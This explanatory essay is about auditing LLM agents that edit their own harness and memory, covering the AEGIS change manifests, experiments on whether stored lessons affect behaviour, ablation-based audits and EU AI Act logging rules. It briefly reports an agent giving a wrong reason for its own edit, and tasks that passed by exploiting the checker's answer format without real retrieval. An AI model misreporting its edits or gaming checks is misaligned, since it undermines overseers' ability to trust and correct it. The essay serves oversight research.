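Saving every version of the readable part is easy. Karten and colleagues recovered the successive versions of the Yellow Legacy battle adviser from one saved file, but such a file shows only what changed. The harness has to record the reason at the time of the edit. The agent's own explanation isn't enough, since in the Power Plant loop the agent gave a wrong reason for its instruction to trust the new tool. A reviewer also needs a link to the moves that led to the edit.

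Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, built an engine called AEGIS that keeps such links. AEGIS plays a whole set of tasks, edits the harness, and plays the set again, so it adapts between runs, but a refiner that works during a game could keep the same records. After each round, one model does four jobs in turn:

1. As the Digester, it condenses the record of each task into a short summary with references to the steps where things went wrong.
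2. As the Planner, it looks for failures that several tasks share and lists which remedies earlier rounds tried.
3. As the Evolver, it writes one or more possible edits, each with a document called a change manifest.
4. As the Critic, it compares each manifest with the evidence, and can accept the edit, reject it or ask once for a revision.

Ordinary code makes the final decision on whether to accept an edit. It checks that the manifest is complete, that any new code runs, and that the agent can still solve the tasks it had already solved. AEGIS saves a version to roll back to for every accepted edit and records every rejected edit with the reason.

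The manifest lists the files the edit changes, the failures that prompted it, the tasks that should start to succeed, and the tasks that might stop succeeding. It also specifies a sign that the agent used the edit, such as at least one call to a new tool. This helps readers of the logs avoid the common mistake of crediting an edit with an improvement when the agent never used it.

#### One edit in GAIA

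GAIA is a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web and reading files. By round 10 of one run, the records contained more than ten attempts to fetch Wikipedia pages, each returning zero characters. The Evolver wrote a tool that requests the text through Wikipedia's API, and recorded in the manifest that a trial had returned 10,529 characters for an article on a railway line. It also named seven tasks that the edit should help. After the change, five of the seven improved, and the success rate rose from 74.8% to 79.6%.

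Even an audit trail this clear leaves the tool's effect uncertain, because the same edit also restored the harness from round 8 after changes in round 9 had lowered the score. The success rate was 77.7% before that drop, so the restoration alone may account for about three of the five points. A rival edit that only restored the old harness would have been an ideal comparison, but the Critic rejected it.

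Although the prediction was correct, some of the newly solved tasks had passed because of regularities in the answer format the checker accepted, without the agent retrieving the information. AEGIS discovered this in the next round when it examined the records of how each task had passed. The problem was visible only in those records, since the score and the manifest's predictions both looked good. AEGIS then restricted the tool to tasks where the agent could cross-check the output in a second way.

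#### What the HarnessX experiments tested

The experiments mostly measured performance. Success rates rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across all 15, though each figure comes from the best round on the same tasks that guided the edits. In a separate comparison on GAIA, AEGIS reached 87.4% and a single agent that did all four jobs in one session reached 86.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra documents at least didn't make AEGIS perform worse, and it used about 12% fewer tokens.

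AEGIS provides the material for an audit, and the predictions may be the most useful part. In a run on the household game AlfWorld, the share of predicted improvements that came true fell from 80% in round 3 to zero in round 7. A reviewer could have seen from those figures alone that the model was no longer predicting the effects of its edits correctly. Chen, Lu and colleagues didn't test whether a person with the manifests finds a bad edit sooner than a person without them. AEGIS can require human approval for risky edits, but they never switched this on. The Critic isn't an outside auditor, because it runs on the same model that wrote the edit.

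### Whether stored text drives behaviour

An auditor who reads "squares remove walls of their own colour" in an agent's notes will naturally assume that the agent acts on it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by altering what an agent had stored and checking whether its results changed. They used four existing memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks.

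They separated two kinds of stored experience. Raw experience is the step-by-step record of earlier attempts, and condensed experience is the lessons a model drew from them. They altered the records by deleting the content but keeping the heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons by deleting the content, damaging some of the words, substituting irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or inserting strings of symbols.

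These are results for Qwen3-235B on AlfWorld:

| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| Records and lessons, unaltered | 78.4% |
| Its own earlier records deleted | 71.6% |
| Example records collected in advance, replaced with unrelated ones | 47.8% |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Its success rate on AlfWorld fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in its own earlier records. Changing the lessons had little consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and between 47% and 56% when the researchers altered its lessons in various ways.

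One possible explanation is that the agents ignored the lessons because they had the records to copy from. Zhao and colleagues checked this with ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols or irrelevant statements made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly. The agent seems to have benefited from having any block of text in that position. An auditor who saw the score fall without the lessons, and then read them, would have wrongly credited their content for the difference.

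The researchers also estimated how strongly each part of the input influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence at any stage of the computation, the records had moderate influence, and the agent's most recent moves dominated the later stages.

This is a serious objection to auditing by reading alone, but the experiments don't show that lessons never matter. They mostly measured the average success rate, which can stay the same when lessons help with some tasks and hurt with others. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which an agent succeeded without its lessons and failed with them. In many of these, the agent followed outdated advice or drifted towards a task that the lesson described. The damaged lessons are also a weak test, because the published example is still easy to follow despite a few missing words. The lessons were often vague too, such as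 advice to refine a search that returns the wrong results. A note that a red key opens red doors is much easier to act on.

Stored text can change what an agent does, as when misleading memories made GPT-5's advice less safe. But an auditor can learn only what the agent might do by reading a lesson in its notes, and needs an experiment to find out whether the agent does it. Programs are easier to audit in this respect because a saved skill's code determines which buttons it presses, although the model still decides when to use the skill.

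### Keeping up with the edits

One round of AEGIS on 103 GAIA questions produces about ten million tokens of records. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 500 hours to read them. The Digester reduces them to about ten thousand tokens, or half an hour's reading. Reviewers can therefore keep up only by relying on a model's summary, though they can check it for a few tasks by following its references. Reading code is slower still, and in one set of ARC-AGI-3 runs an agent wrote 734 scripts.

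The number of edits matters because a reviewer can't always judge each one separately. In a run of *HarnessX* with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent answered customers of a simulated telephone company. In five consecutive rounds, AEGIS added another reminder to the agent's instructions or to the code that enforces them. The share of conversations that followed the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. The Critic pointed out that all five edits were of the same type, but approved a sixth because its predictions had been accurate so far. The share then fell to 80.7%. AEGIS recovered two rounds later by replacing the reminders with a single structural change.

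The rule against breaking solved tasks didn't prevent this. Chen, Lu and colleagues explain that the agent attempts each task twice and a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the task counts as solved with probability

$$1-(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, this probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.84, so the check usually misses a large decline. That explains the slow decline well, but it doesn't explain as well the loss of 14 points in one round, which a trial of the sixth reminder on the solved tasks should have revealed. The published algorithm doesn't show such a trial before an edit takes effect, so the damage may have shown only when the agent next played.

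Harm can also come from the accumulation of entries, even when no single edit is at fault. *Hippo* (2026) finds that an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can lose its early gains and end up performing worse than with no memory. An auditor could therefore approve every entry on its merits and still miss that the memory as a whole does harm.

### Replay, removal and approval

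With a saved game, the auditor can measure an edit's effect directly by starting several copies of the agent just before the edit, half with the old carried state and half with the new. For an agent that sends emails or issues refunds, the auditor needs a simulated copy of the outside world, and the test's reliability depends on how closely that copy matches the real one.

To find out what one entry contributes, the auditor deletes it from the new state and repeats the test. If $Y(z)$ is the average result with carried state $z$, the contribution of entry $i$ is

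$$\Delta_i = Y(z) - Y(z \setminus i),$$

where $z \setminus i$ means the state without that entry. The result can be the score, but it is often more informative to count a specific action, such as how often the agent pushes a closed door.

A $\Delta_i$ of zero doesn't prove that an entry is inactive, because another entry may hold the same information. To detect this, the auditor has to delete the two together, and 100 entries make 4,950 pairs. An auditor looking for the source of one unwanted behaviour can search much faster by deleting half the entries, checking whether the behaviour persists, and repeating the test on the half that contains the source. If a single entry is responsible, this finds it among 1,000 in about ten rounds. The method can fail if the behaviour depends on two entries together.

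Undoing an edit raises the same difficulty. Restoring the old text is simple, but the agent may have written other notes based on the edit, and a provider's hidden reasoning state may still contain the lesson. If the harness recorded which entries were in the input whenever the agent wrote a new one, an auditor could at least find the notes that might derive from the faulty one. Restoring the carried state can't bring back a rare item that the agent used up because of a false note, so someone would have to restore the game as well.

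Since nobody can test every edit this way, it makes sense to require approval only for those with the widest effects. A note about a dead end in a cave can be saved without approval. A change to the standing instructions affects every later move, and code that acts without the model looking first, like the Pokémon agent's routine for pressing a series of buttons, can take many actions before anyone notices a mistake. *HarnessX* limits what code can change at each point in the agent's cycle, which provides a mechanical way to sort edits. For example, code that runs after a tool call may alter the tool's result, while code at the end of a step may only read. The sorting isn't perfect, since each of the telephone company's reminders would have looked minor.

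In a game that pauses between moves, an agent can wait for approval of its new instructions without being disadvantaged. An agent that serves customers can keep using its old instructions until the new ones are approved.

### An audit of one memory entry

One case that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail shows what auditing a single entry involves. The agent works on a shopping site using stored lessons. A customer asks how much refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022.

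The third entry in the agent's memory is advice not to open an order's details if the total is already visible. The paper doesn't report the entry's exact wording or when the agent wrote it. A memory store that keeps versions would record both.

The paper also does not identify the task behind the entry. The agent may have learned it from a customer who wanted only the total, in which case the advice was sound but too broad. An auditor could settle this in minutes if the entry linked to the original record.

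With its lessons, the agent considered opening the order to check the shipping fee, but cited the third entry and decided not to. It answered $2,126.32, the total for order 177, which the evaluation marked as a failure. Without any lessons, the agent opened the details of order 170 and answered $365.42 ($350.42 for the goods and $15 for shipping), which the evaluation marked as a success.

The two runs don't show that the entry caused the failure or should be removed. The second run lacked all the lessons, and the agent also looked at different orders in the two runs, which advice about opening details doesn't explain. The marks are also doubtful. The first answer dates order 177 to October 2022, while another example in the same paper dates order 170 to May 2023. The customer asked about 2022, so the answer marked successful appears to be about the wrong order.

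A sound test would start the agent from the same page with the same question under three conditions, perhaps ten times each: with all its lessons, with all except the third, and with none. The auditor would count how often the agent opens the order's details, and compare its answers with the shop's records instead of relying on the evaluation. If the agent opens the details much more often without the third lesson, that lesson was keeping it from opening them. If it does so only when every lesson is gone, another lesson probably contains similar advice.

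The auditor might repair the entry by narrowing it to "the order list is enough if the customer asks only for the total", rather than deleting it, because the shortcut saves time on simpler questions. The auditor would then repeat the refund question and a few earlier tasks in which the agent had used the entry, and keep the old wording in case the new one does worse.

### What the EU AI Act requires

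The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use these systems will generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The Act also has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must design these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as one. These rules don't mention weights, so they plausibly cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions. It is less clear how a developer could describe in advance what such an agent will write.

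None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems built into products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

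The high-risk areas include education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An agent that plays Pokémon is not covered, but one that screens job applicants and revises its own notes on what makes a good candidate probably would be. A log of that agent's decisions would be of limited use unless it also recorded which version of the notes the agent had for each decision. Without that record, nobody could rerun a rejected application to check whether a lesson the agent had added to its notes caused the rejection.
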